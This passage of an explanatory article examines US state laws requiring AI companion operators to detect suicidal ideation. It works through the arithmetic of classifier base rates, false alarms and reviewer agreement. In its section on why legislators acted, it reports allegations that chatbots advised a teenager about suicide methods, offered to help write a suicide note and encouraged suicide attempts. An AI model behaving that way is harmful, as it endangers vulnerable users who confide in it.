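# Base rates, false alarms and the costs of legally required harm detection in AI systems

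## What the laws require AI systems to detect

Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to people in the state to maintain a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and referring that user to a crisis service such as the 988 lifeline. California has required a similar protocol since January 2026. An AI companion is, roughly, a chatbot that remembers its users and talks with them about personal matters as a friend or partner might. By December 2026, twelve US states had passed laws of this kind. A wider digital safety bill was still before the Canadian Parliament in October.

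An operator (the company that offers the AI system and carries the legal duty) will usually rely on a harm classifier to meet that duty. This software scores messages, conversations or users for signs of a defined risk and flags those above a set score. Any classifier will miss some people who are in danger and flag some who are not. Because people in danger are a small share of all users, wrong flags can outnumber right ones even when the classifier is good. Doctors who screen for rare conditions have long had the same problem. The new laws extend it to chatbots and leave most of it for operators, regulators and courts to resolve.

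### New York and California

New York enacted Article 47 of its General Business Law in May 2025, and the law took effect on November 5 of that year, as Mitrani notes in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The act, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers a system that simulates a human relationship by doing three things together: keeping information from earlier sessions to personalize the exchange, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes customer service bots, internal business tools and products marketed mainly for research or technical help.

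Under section 1701 of New York's AI companion law (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025), nobody may offer an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to a user's statements about self-harm or signs of suicidal ideation. Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thinking about suicide. On detecting either, the system must show a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. The act defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to die. It does not define suicidal ideation, and what the term covers is disputed. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

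The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs". The law took effect in January 2026, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*. Its central requirement is that operators have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a crisis referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", which implies a duty to detect such expressions. The word "detect" appears only later, in the list of what operators must report to the state each year from July 2027.

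That reporting section also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The act does not explain the phrase, and unlike the annual report, this requirement has no start date of its own. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue the operator directly.

### The other ten states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists ten more states with such laws. Only Hawaii's was already in force. The table summarizes the laws in all twelve states.

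| State | In force from | What the user must express | Standard in the text | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Nov 5, 2025 | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | "reasonable efforts" to detect | Attorney general |
| California | Jan 2026 | Suicidal ideation, suicide, self-harm | "evidence-based methods" to measure | Injured persons |
| Hawaii | Jul 14, 2026 | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | "evidence-based methods" to measure | State only |
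| Colorado | Jan 1, 2027 | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Protocol for user prompts | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | Jan 1, 2027 | Risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence | "evidence-based methods" to detect | Attorney general only |
| Rhode Island | Jan 1, 2027 | Possible suicidal ideation, self-harm or physical harm to others | Protocol for "addressing" these | Attorney general |
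| Washington | Jan 1, 2027 | Suicidal ideation, self-harm, eating disorders | "reasonable methods" to identify | Attorney general, injured persons |
| Oregon | 2027 | Ideation or intent, for suicide or self-harm | "evidence-based methods" to detect | Injured persons |
| Georgia | Jul 1, 2027 | "Severe harm", eating-disorder self-harm | "reasonable methods" to identify | Attorney general |
| Idaho | Jul 1, 2027 | Suicidal ideation | "reasonable efforts" to respond | Attorney general only |
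| Iowa | 2027 | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | "reasonable efforts" to refer | Attorney general only |
| Nebraska | Jul 1, 2027 | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | "reasonable efforts" to respond | Attorney general only |

The laws differ in how broadly they define the systems they cover. Hawaii, Georgia, Oregon and Rhode Island follow New York's three-part description. Washington and Connecticut, like California, consider whether a chatbot gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader definitions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), for example, covers any publicly accessible system that "primarily simulates human conversation", which describes a general-purpose assistant better than New York's definition does. (Tobey and colleagues also put Connecticut in the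 broad group, but the definition in its act is close to Washington's.) Much of the political argument concerned children, but the crisis protocols apply to users of every age, so operators have to search everyone's conversations.

The laws of New York, Connecticut, Georgia, Oregon and Washington explicitly include a duty to detect or identify. Several other states' laws mention only responding. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) requires a protocol "to respond to user prompts regarding suicidal ideation", and the Nebraska Legislature used nearly the same words in its bill, adding self-harm. I doubt legislators saw much difference between the two wordings. A Nebraska Legislature committee statement supports that reading, since it described the bill's protocol as one that "detects" such prompts.

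The Idaho and Nebraska laws apply the words "reasonable efforts" to providing a response. In court, an operator accused of failing to detect a user who needed one could therefore argue that the law requires effort in responding to users but not in detecting them.

All of the laws cover suicide in some form, and Idaho's section covers nothing else. Article 47 covers only harm to the user. A separate New York bill, summarized by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025), would have added possible physical and financial harm to others. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) counts eating disorders as self-harm. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7350 Substitute A* (2026) includes possible physical harm to others. Legislators amended that text again before it became law, but the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety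 guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) describes the signed version in the same terms.

Georgia's list is the longest and the most oddly drafted. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* requires a protocol for detecting "severe harm or related emotional crises", and it defines severe harm as significant injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A user can express a wish or a plan, but an injury is an outcome, and it is hard to know what an "expression" of one would be. The act also does not define an emotional crisis.

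Operators must first give the user a crisis referral, a notice that directs them to a hotline or similar service. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) specifies contact details and a link for 988, or for a youth line if the operator identifies the user as under 25. Some states require more if the warning signs continue. Oregon requires "additional intervention" for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, and Georgia requires escalation procedures for "repeated or severe crisis indicators". Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado also requires escalation procedures. The Oregon and Georgia texts do not specify what that further step should be, and neither mentions the police.

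Attorneys general do most of the enforcing. California and Oregon allow private suits. Washington allows both private suits and enforcement by its attorney general, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Connecticut, Hawaii, Iowa and Nebraska bar private suits, as does Idaho, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, also lists New Hampshire among the states that allow private suits. New Hampshire is not one of the twelve states, so the count depends somewhat on which laws one includes.

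### "Evidence-based methods"

Operators who rely on summaries of these laws may well prepare for the wrong standard. The laws in California, Hawaii, Oregon and Connecticut all contain the phrase "evidence-based methods", and Connecticut's, like Oregon's, also refers directly to clinical practice. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an operator must use evidence-based methods to detect the risk. If the user expresses it again after a referral, the operator must refer the user onward in a way consistent with "clinical best practices and expertise". Tobey and colleagues incorrectly treat Oregon's law as the only one that refers directly to clinical practice, and Hawaii's "evidence-based methods" as the only indirect reference. An earlier summary by DLA Piper (2026), the firm where they work, gave Connecticut's detection standard as "reasonable efforts",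 which is New York's phrase.

It is less clear whether Colorado's law requires response protocols to be evidence-based. Healthier Colorado (2026), which supported the bill, described the bill's response protocols that way, but the term does not appear in the legislature's summary of the enacted law.

Published effective dates can also be wrong. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives October 1, 2026 as the effective date for Connecticut. Parts of the Connecticut act took effect then, but its sections on AI companions start on January 1, 2027. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took effect on approval, which Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026) dates to July 14, 2026.

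Of the four states that require evidence-based methods, Oregon and Connecticut require them for *detecting* what a user expresses, while California and Hawaii require them for *measuring* suicidal ideation. Measuring could mean judging how serious one person's thoughts are or estimating how common such thoughts are among all users, and an operator would build different things for each. California's sentence is in a section about annual statistics, which gives some support to the second reading.

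The term "evidence-based" describes where a method comes from, but doesn't limit how often the method can be wrong. A questionnaire or classifier can be supported by a respectable published study and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

None of the state statutes sets a minimum share of at-risk users that an operator must find, a maximum share of flags that may be wrong, or a score at which a system must act. Colorado's official summary doesn't mention any either. Hanson writes that none of the laws sets "a specific threshold for ending a chatbot conversation". The closest the laws come to a threshold is a qualifying word. Connecticut's duty covers expressions "clearly indicating" a risk, which suggests that an operator need not act on vague remarks, while Rhode Island's covers "possible" suicidal ideation, which suggests that it must. An operator that uses one system nationwide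 has to satisfy both laws.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada is considering Bill C-34, which would enact a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act. The scheme includes a dedicated public body, whereas the American states rely on attorneys general and private plaintiffs. On October 19, 2026, the government tabled the bill's Charter Statement, a document on constitutional rights that the justice minister must prepare for every government bill.

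That statement, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists the rights that the bill may engage, including free expression, liberty and protection against unreasonable search. If rules under the bill ever required operators to scan conversations, how often the scans picked out the wrong people would be relevant to two of the tests the statement describes. Under the first, a law is overbroad if it captures some conduct that has no relation to its purpose. Under the second, a law that authorizes a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

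### Classifiers, thresholds and their errors

A classifier is a program that sorts things into groups. A spam filter, for example, scores each incoming email on how much it resembles spam and moves it to the junk folder if the score is high enough. A harm classifier scores signs of risk in the same way and acts when the score reaches a set level, called the *threshold*. The laws could have specified this threshold, but they set no numbers, so the operator has to choose it.

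A *case* is a message, conversation or user that actually has the state the law requires the system to detect. A *flag* is the classifier's signal that a case may be present. A *false alarm* is a flag where there is no case, as when someone writes that an exam is killing them. A *miss* is a case the classifier does not flag.

Suppose an operator runs a classifier over 1,000 conversations, and the user really is expressing suicidal thoughts in 20 of them. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

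| | Cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 (false alarms) | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 (misses) | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of all conversations that are cases (20 of 1,000, or 2%). *Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of cases that the classifier flags (18 of 20, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (931 of 980, or 95%). *Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flags that are cases (18 of 67, or about 27%).

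The classifier flags nine out of ten of the people who are at risk and only one in twenty of those who are not, yet nearly three out of four of its flags are wrong. A company defending its "reasonable efforts" would presumably quote the first two figures, while a user who had received an unwanted crisis notice would care more about the third. Plain accuracy, the share of conversations sorted correctly, is close to useless here because this classifier gets 949 of 1,000 right, while a program that never flagged anybody would get 980.

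Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator lowers it, the classifier might catch one of the two people it missed but raise 49 more false alarms. Recall would rise to 95%, and precision would fall to about 16%. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given classifier the operator has to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each additional case detected, and none of the state laws specifies that number.

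### Why legislators acted, and why detection is hard to legislate

Legislators were responding to deaths. Aloha State Daily's *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (2026) gave as background to Hawaii's bills the case of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had advised him about methods. The Rhode Island legislature's announcement cited parents' testimony to Congress that AI companions failed to refer their children to crisis resources, and that one chatbot offered to help write a suicide note. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's law, said in the Colorado House Democrats' *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (2026) that chatbots "have encouraged suicide attempts".

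These accounts contain two separate complaints. One is that a chatbot made things worse, which a rule about its output would address. The other is that a person disclosed a crisis and got no help, which only detection can address. On this second complaint, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* lists an "opportunity for intervention in moments of behavioral health crisis" among the issues legislators considered. The case for a mandate is strong here because the user has already told the chatbot, quite possibly nobody else knows, and a hotline number is very easy to display.

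The same statutes also require operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human. This disclosure does not depend on anything about the user, so an official can check it by opening the app, reading the notice and waiting three hours for the next one. Compliance with a detection rule is harder to check because the operator has to infer the user's state of mind from text, and a single missed or detected case does not prove how good the system is. Hanson is not aware of any "scalable, highly accurate or universally validated methods" for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings, and notes that operators must set their protocols while hoping for guidance on what regulators will accept.

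Critics have asked for more precise drafting. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *AI Companions (H 7350Aam, S 2195Aam)* (2026) supported the aim of that state's bill but raised concerns about an open-ended term in it. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* called for "clear, objective requirements on concrete product features". But the foundation's own proposal on suicide, a protocol that refers the user to a crisis service when a prompt concerns suicidal ideation, also specifies no error rate.

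Writing a numerical standard into the statute is difficult because one number isn't enough. An operator could meet a 95% recall requirement by flagging nearly everyone, or a specificity requirement by flagging no one. A workable rule would need at least two numbers, an agreed set of test conversations, and people to decide which of those conversations are cases.

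## Deciding what counts as a case

The people who label those test conversations need a definition of a case, but most of the state laws give little more than the phrase "suicidal ideation". The operator has to write the rest of the definition before anyone can count misses or false alarms. Its choices can greatly change a classifier's measured error rates, even if the software stays the same.

### What users say and what they will do

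A case could be defined as a user who has expressed suicidal thoughts, or predictively, as one who will attempt suicide in the next month. A user who writes, "I've thought about killing myself most weeks since I was fifteen, and I know I'm never going to," is plainly a case under the first definition. Under the second, the user probably isn't one, though nobody can be sure until the month is over. Someone who has decided to die might ask a chatbot only how to rehome two cats, and would be a case under the predictive definition but not the first.

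Reviewers can label expressions by reading the conversation. They could label predictions only by finding out what happened to the user afterwards, which a chatbot operator can almost never do. Most of the state laws refer to what a user expresses, which is the easier of the two to label. Oregon's law is less clear because it also covers "intent", which Hanson notes an operator may have to infer from indirect signals.

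Operators can also end up measuring how harmful a text is to other readers instead of the writer's own risk. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, point out that researchers use "suicide content detection" to mean either one. A polite goodbye note is alarming about its writer even though it is harmless to read, and a post that explains a method may reveal little about its author despite being dangerous to others. An operator that buys a ready-made moderation tool to comply with these laws is getting one that was built to find content that breaks a policy, rather than to assess the writer's risk.

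### Messages, conversations and users

Imagine that 1,000 people each send 50 messages in a week, spread over five conversations, and that two of them disclose suicidal thoughts, each in three messages across two conversations. The base rate is then 6 in 50,000 messages (0.012%), 4 in 5,000 conversations (0.08%) or 2 in 1,000 users (0.2%). The user figure would be higher over a year, because other people would disclose suicidal thoughts in other weeks, so it means little without a stated period.

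OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for both weekly users and messages. The user estimate covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message estimate also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so nobody outside the company can convert one into the other.

Treating each message as a case allows the fastest response but carries the greatest risk of misreading. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. One user had explained a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colors for the level of risk. When the user later sent only the symbols and colors, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag them. The chatbot itself recognized the code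 and offered crisis resources, presumably because the explanation was still in its context.

Even a whole conversation may be too small a unit. In the same audit, a user talked about self-harm and got no hotline number, which the team counted as a failure. That user had received crisis resources seven days earlier and received them again three days later, so an operator counting users over two weeks would have recorded no failure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests of this kind. An operator that chooses a larger unit therefore has to store more about its users' mental health.

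Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SuiChat-CN*, studied how much context matters in Chinese-language Telegram groups about suicide. They assembled 13,312 excerpts in six categories, from no risk to attempting suicide and encouraging it. In one excerpt, a member used the words "die" and "suicide" out of annoyance at losing a game. In another, a member wrote about "salt" and wanting to "leave", which in that group meant drugs and dying.

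The team then showed language models only the first 30% of each excerpt, then 50%, and so on up to the whole. The models recognized harmless excerpts almost immediately, but they did poorly on suicide attempts until most of the excerpt was visible. Part of that delay probably comes from how the team made the excerpts. They started from a suspicious message and added what came before and after it, so the first 30% would often have ended before that message. When the team showed the models only the suspicious message, most of the leading models lost just a few points out of 100. Context helped, but single messages still contained much of the evidence in this dataset. The late recognition of attempts is more worrying for an operator that scores a conversation once, near the start, than for one that keeps scoring as it goes on.

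### Where to draw the line

The operator also has to decide how much to include beyond open statements of intent. The table applies two invented definitions to seven invented messages. Under the narrow definition, a case is a message in which the user states a current intention or plan to die by suicide. Under the broad one, it is any message that deals seriously with suicide or self-harm, whoever it is about and whatever the reason.

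| Message | Type | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've chosen the night and I'm writing the letters now." | Active intent | Case | Case |
| "Most mornings I wish I hadn't woken up." | Passive ideation | No | Case |
| "I tried to kill myself at nineteen. I'm forty now and glad it failed." | Past attempt | No | Case |
| "In chapter nine Marta decides to end her life. Help me write her last letter." | Fiction | No | Case |
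| "How have suicide rates changed since 1990? It's for my dissertation." | Research | No | Case |
| "My flatmate is giving his things away and says we won't have to worry about him soon." | Worry about a friend | No | Case |
| "This spreadsheet makes me want to die." | Figure of speech | No | No |

A classifier that flagged the first six messages would have a precision of 100% under the broad definition and 17% under the narrow one. If it flagged only the first message, its recall would be 17% under the broad definition and 100% under the narrow one. An operator can therefore report a better figure by choosing the definition after seeing the flags.

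Neither definition fits the statutes well. The narrow definition would leave out people with passive ideation, who wish to be dead or not to exist but have no plan to bring it about. Krishnan and colleagues' clinical scale counts this as suicidal ideation, so most of these laws seem meant to cover these people. The broad definition includes the novelist and the worried flatmate, who have expressed no suicidal thoughts of their own.

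Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses something close to the broad definition. Its published protocol covers users who ask how to help someone else in distress, as well as fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. Ash also shows its crisis banner to users who mention a past attempt but no current risk. Both choices are reasonable when the flag only brings up a banner with phone numbers, but they make the number of banners a poor measure of the number of suicidal users. According to Hanson, most of the chatbot laws with these protocols also require operators to report or publish their total referrals. An operator with a broad definition could report several times as many referrals as a competitor with similar users and a narrower definition.

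A graded scale avoids having to draw a single line. Krishnan and colleagues use four levels:

- *Indicator*: the writer mentions suicide but shows no clear personal risk, as when worrying about a friend.
- *Ideation*: the writer expresses passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress.
- *Behavior*: the writer has active suicidal thoughts along with signs such as considering a method.
- *Attempt*: the writer describes an attempt, "past or imminent", or is in immediate danger.

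Each level calls for a different response, ranging from offering resources to providing emergency care. But it is sometimes hard to assign a message to a level. For example, the top level, read literally, includes the forty-year-old in the table who is glad to be alive.

### How far experts agree

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether a chatbot's response was desirable. This figure doesn't measure how often they would agree on whether a user was suicidal.

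Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, gave clinicians a similar task to validate VERA-MH, an open-source safety test for chatbots. Six clinicians rated five aspects of the chatbot's behavior in 90 simulated conversations, and three of them rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same rating about 75% of the time. In the most common disagreement, one clinician saw best practice and another saw a high potential for harm. All six worked for the same company, Spring Health, and had trained together on the scoring guide, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

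The same clinicians also judged how suicidal each simulated user was, which is closer to labeling cases. Their ratings matched the level the designers intended 72% of the time. When the two differed, the clinicians nearly always rated the risk lower, though the simulated users may have conveyed less risk than the designers intended.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the task that the laws create. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology labeled 94 messages that users had sent to chatbots. They chose the same category for 81 messages but exactly the same severity for only 59. For 80 messages, they agreed on whether the reply needed to include a crisis resource.

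Some of the agreement in that last figure, 85%, would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. Here chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64% of messages, and kappa was 0.59. The correction matters more as cases become rarer. Two reviewers who each picked 1% of messages at random would agree on 98% of all messages. Chance could also explain some of the 97% agreement that Stamatis and colleagues report for the sessions their psychologists reviewed, since about three-quarters of those sessions contained no risk content.

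Other teams report higher agreement, but under easier conditions. Three psychiatrists applied Krishnan and colleagues' four levels to the same posts and never differed by more than one level, but they compared only 20 posts, all from a Reddit forum about suicide. Wang and colleagues raised their annotators' kappa from 0.57 to 0.73 by rewriting the guidelines three times, and it later reached 0.84 to 0.88. Clearer definitions evidently help, but the team also discarded excerpts on which the annotators could not reach a majority, which an operator cannot do with its hardest conversations.

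### Passive suicidal thoughts

Hanson writes that "recent pilot studies" have found a "critical gap" in language models, which respond well when a user states a suicidal intention outright but inconsistently when the thoughts are passive or ambiguous. Hanson's example is a user who wrote, "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen."

Both the phrase and the example come from one small pilot, *Evaluating LLMs for Suicide Risk Detection*, in which Keskin entered 60 short vignettes into Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in a new chat. Twenty described distress without suicide risk, 20 described suicidal thoughts without a plan, and 20 described imminent risk. The model's answers generally became more urgent as the risk rose. It answered the sentence about wondering about death with a long passage on the biology and culture of dying, and gave no crisis resources.

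This is the only missed vignette that Keskin describes. The abstract of the journal version, *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026), also mentions one missed vignette. The model handled another passive statement well, expressing concern and giving the 988 number when the user wished to go to sleep and not wake up. Keskin had no independent measure of how reliably the answers were coded.

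One sentence cannot establish how often models miss passive ideation, and this one is also hard to label. A person who wonders about death, but not about how or when, may be having suicidal thoughts or may just be afraid of dying.

Larger tests point in the same direction. The three models in *Between Help and Harm* (2025) were generally reliable with explicit disclosures but weak with indirect ones. Most of the eight models in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) struggled with subtle cues. Companies have since replaced many of those models, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. If a gap remains, an operator that leaves passive ideation out of its definition will report higher recall than one that includes it.

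### How labeling mistakes distort the results

Suppose that 0.15% of users are cases, which is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Among 100,000 users, 150 are cases and 99,850 are not. If reviewers find every case but also wrongly label 1% of the non-cases, they add about 1,000 people, for a total of about 1,150. About 87% of the users labeled as cases are then mistakes, and the base rate appears to be 1.15% instead of 0.15%.

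A perfect classifier tested against those labels would flag the 150 real cases and nobody else. It would appear to have missed about 1,000 people, so its measured recall would be 13%. A worse classifier that made the same mistakes as the reviewers would score higher. As a rule of thumb, wrong positive labels outnumber right ones once the reviewers' error rate on non-cases exceeds the base rate. These reviewers would have to judge about 99.85% of non-cases correctly for even half of their positive labels to be right.

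A second reviewer who checks every labeled case can remove most of the wrong labels. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, only about 10 of the 1,000 wrong labels remain, alongside the 150 right ones. But ambiguous messages tend to mislead both reviewers. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first reviewer's mistakes, 500 wrong labels would remain, and more than three-quarters of the labeled cases would still be wrong.

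In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues used a language model as the reviewer for the first 10,000 sessions. They ran it four times and treated any session it flagged at least once as a possible case. The safety classifier had flagged 300 of the resulting 576 sessions, an apparent recall of 52%. Clinical psychologists then read the other 276 and found no risk content in 231 of them. Excluding those 231 raises the recall to 87% (300 of 345).

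Even the 87% is a favorable estimate, because it is calculated as if all 300 sessions flagged by both systems were real cases, which the psychologists did not check, and it leaves out any case that both systems missed. For the next 10,000 sessions, the team required the language model to flag a session in at least three of its four runs. The psychologists still found no risk content in 33 of the 68 sessions they read.

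### The dispute over the legal standard

Critics of the phrase "evidence-based methods", such as Hanson, point out that researchers have reached little consensus on which signals best predict self-harm. Hanson also knows of no validated method outside clinics. Both objections are about prediction. An operator that only has to detect what users express can gather evidence by comparing its flags with careful reviewers' labels. The objections are therefore much weaker if regulators read the laws as covering expression alone, though disagreement among reviewers would still limit the precision of that evidence.

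Defenders can reply that a flexible standard lets practice improve, whereas a method written into law would soon be out of date. Krishnan and colleagues' results partly support this. On a score that averages performance across the four levels, with a maximum of 1, the best vendor moderation tool reached 0.395, while a language model using a psychiatrist's written definitions reached 0.562 with no extra training. A statute naming moderation tools as the approved method would have locked in the weaker option. But the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and labeled the posts, so part of the gain may only reflect the model's agreement with him.

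The weakness of a flexible standard is that operators describe their own compliance. Anthropic writes in its protocol that it draws on in-house expertise, outside partners and "evidence-based frameworks", and that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems. The protocol names no clinical scale and gives no error rates, so a regulator could not use it to tell whether detection had improved from one year to the next. Hanson wants policymakers to clarify safe harbors, the conditions under which an operator would be protected from liability. One sensible condition would be that the operator publish its definition of a case and how often its reviewers agree when applying it.

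## Calculating how many flags will be wrong

Once an operator has defined a case, it can use the base rate, recall and specificity to estimate how many of its flags will be wrong before it flags anybody. For ChatGPT, the base rate is partly public. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

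OpenAI called these figures an initial analysis and does not appear to have published newer ones. In May 2026, it described such conversations as rare but gave no number. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% was about 560,000.

### 100,000 users in one week

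In the earlier example of 100,000 users in one week, 150 are cases and 99,850 are not. Suppose the operator's classifier has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 142 | 999 | 1,141 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 98,851 | 98,859 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in eight is correct, a precision of 12.5%. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of harmless users, but they outnumber the real cases 666 to 1, so the false flags outnumber the 95% of cases it catches. Across 800 million users, it would produce about 1.1 million correct flags and 8 million wrong ones every week, and miss about 60,000 people it should have flagged.

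A supporter of mandatory detection can fairly answer that these flags are still informative. Before the classifier runs, a given user has a 1 in 667 chance of being a case. That chance rises to 1 in 8 if the user is flagged and falls to about 1 in 13,000 if not. Showing a phone number to eight people to reach one case seems reasonable, though few people would accept the same ratio for police visits.

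The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause (here, that the user is a case) once someone has observed its effect (a flag):

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [(recall × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all users who are cases and get a flag. The denominator adds the share who are not cases but get a flag anyway. In the example, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.0015 = 0.001425. The false alarms add 0.01 × 0.9985 = 0.009985, which makes the denominator 0.01141, and 0.001425 ÷ 0.01141 is about 0.125.

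### Why specificity matters more than recall

Suppose the operator could improve either its classifier's recall or its specificity, but not both. Perfect recall would find the eight people the classifier now misses, which matters a great deal to them, but it would raise precision only from 12.5% to 13.1%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut false alarms from 999 to about 100 and raise precision to 59%.

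The reason is easier to see with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a user is a case are about 1 to 666. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-cases that the classifier flags. Here the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 7. Improving recall can raise the multiplier only to 100, because recall cannot exceed 100%. The false-alarm rate can keep falling, and each tenfold cut multiplies the odds after a flag by ten.

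The next table gives the precision of a classifier with 95% recall at several base rates.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | Specificity 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Messages, psychosis or mania | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.05% | Messages, suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.9% | 4.5% | 32% | 83% |
| 0.07% | Weekly users, psychosis or mania | 1.3% | 6.2% | 40% | 87% |
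| 0.15% | Weekly users, suicidal planning or intent | 2.8% | 12.5% | 59% | 93% |
| 1% | A mental health chatbot | 16% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | A balanced test set | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

An operator whose users come to talk about their mental health therefore has a much easier task than the operator of a general assistant. In a random sample of conversations with the chatbot Ash, where the base rate was 1.0%, Stamatis and colleagues measured a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 55% for their language-model reviewer, as the formula predicts. If a law covers both kinds of product, the precision of their flags will be quite different, even if both companies buy the same software.

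Precision also depends on the legal definition of a case. OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit planning or intent, while most of the state laws cover suicidal thoughts in general, so the base rate under those laws is probably higher. If five times as many users counted as cases and the error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 12.5% to 42%. But the error rates might well change, because the additional cases would be vaguer.

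### Estimating the base rate with an imperfect classifier

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates considerably, and the example shows how. The classifier flagged 1.14% of users, nearly eight times the true base rate. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the recall minus the false-alarm rate. The result is (1.141% − 1%) ÷ 0.94, or 0.15%.

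But if the analyst believed the false-alarm rate was 1.1% rather than 1%, the same correction would give an estimate of 0.04%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point would make the estimate miss more than two-thirds of the cases. Mistakes in the reviewers' labels distort the estimate in a similar way.

In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI does not give its system's recall or specificity there, so an outsider can only calculate its precision under various assumptions.

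### Why test results look better than this

Published tests often report a precision of around 90%, usually because the researchers filled the test with cases. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by the health technology company Verily, where most of them work. They used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half described a crisis, with 100 messages for each of nine types, including suicide, self-harm, abuse, psychosis and a mixed type. The other half dealt with ordinary health matters such as appointments, insurance bills and lab results.

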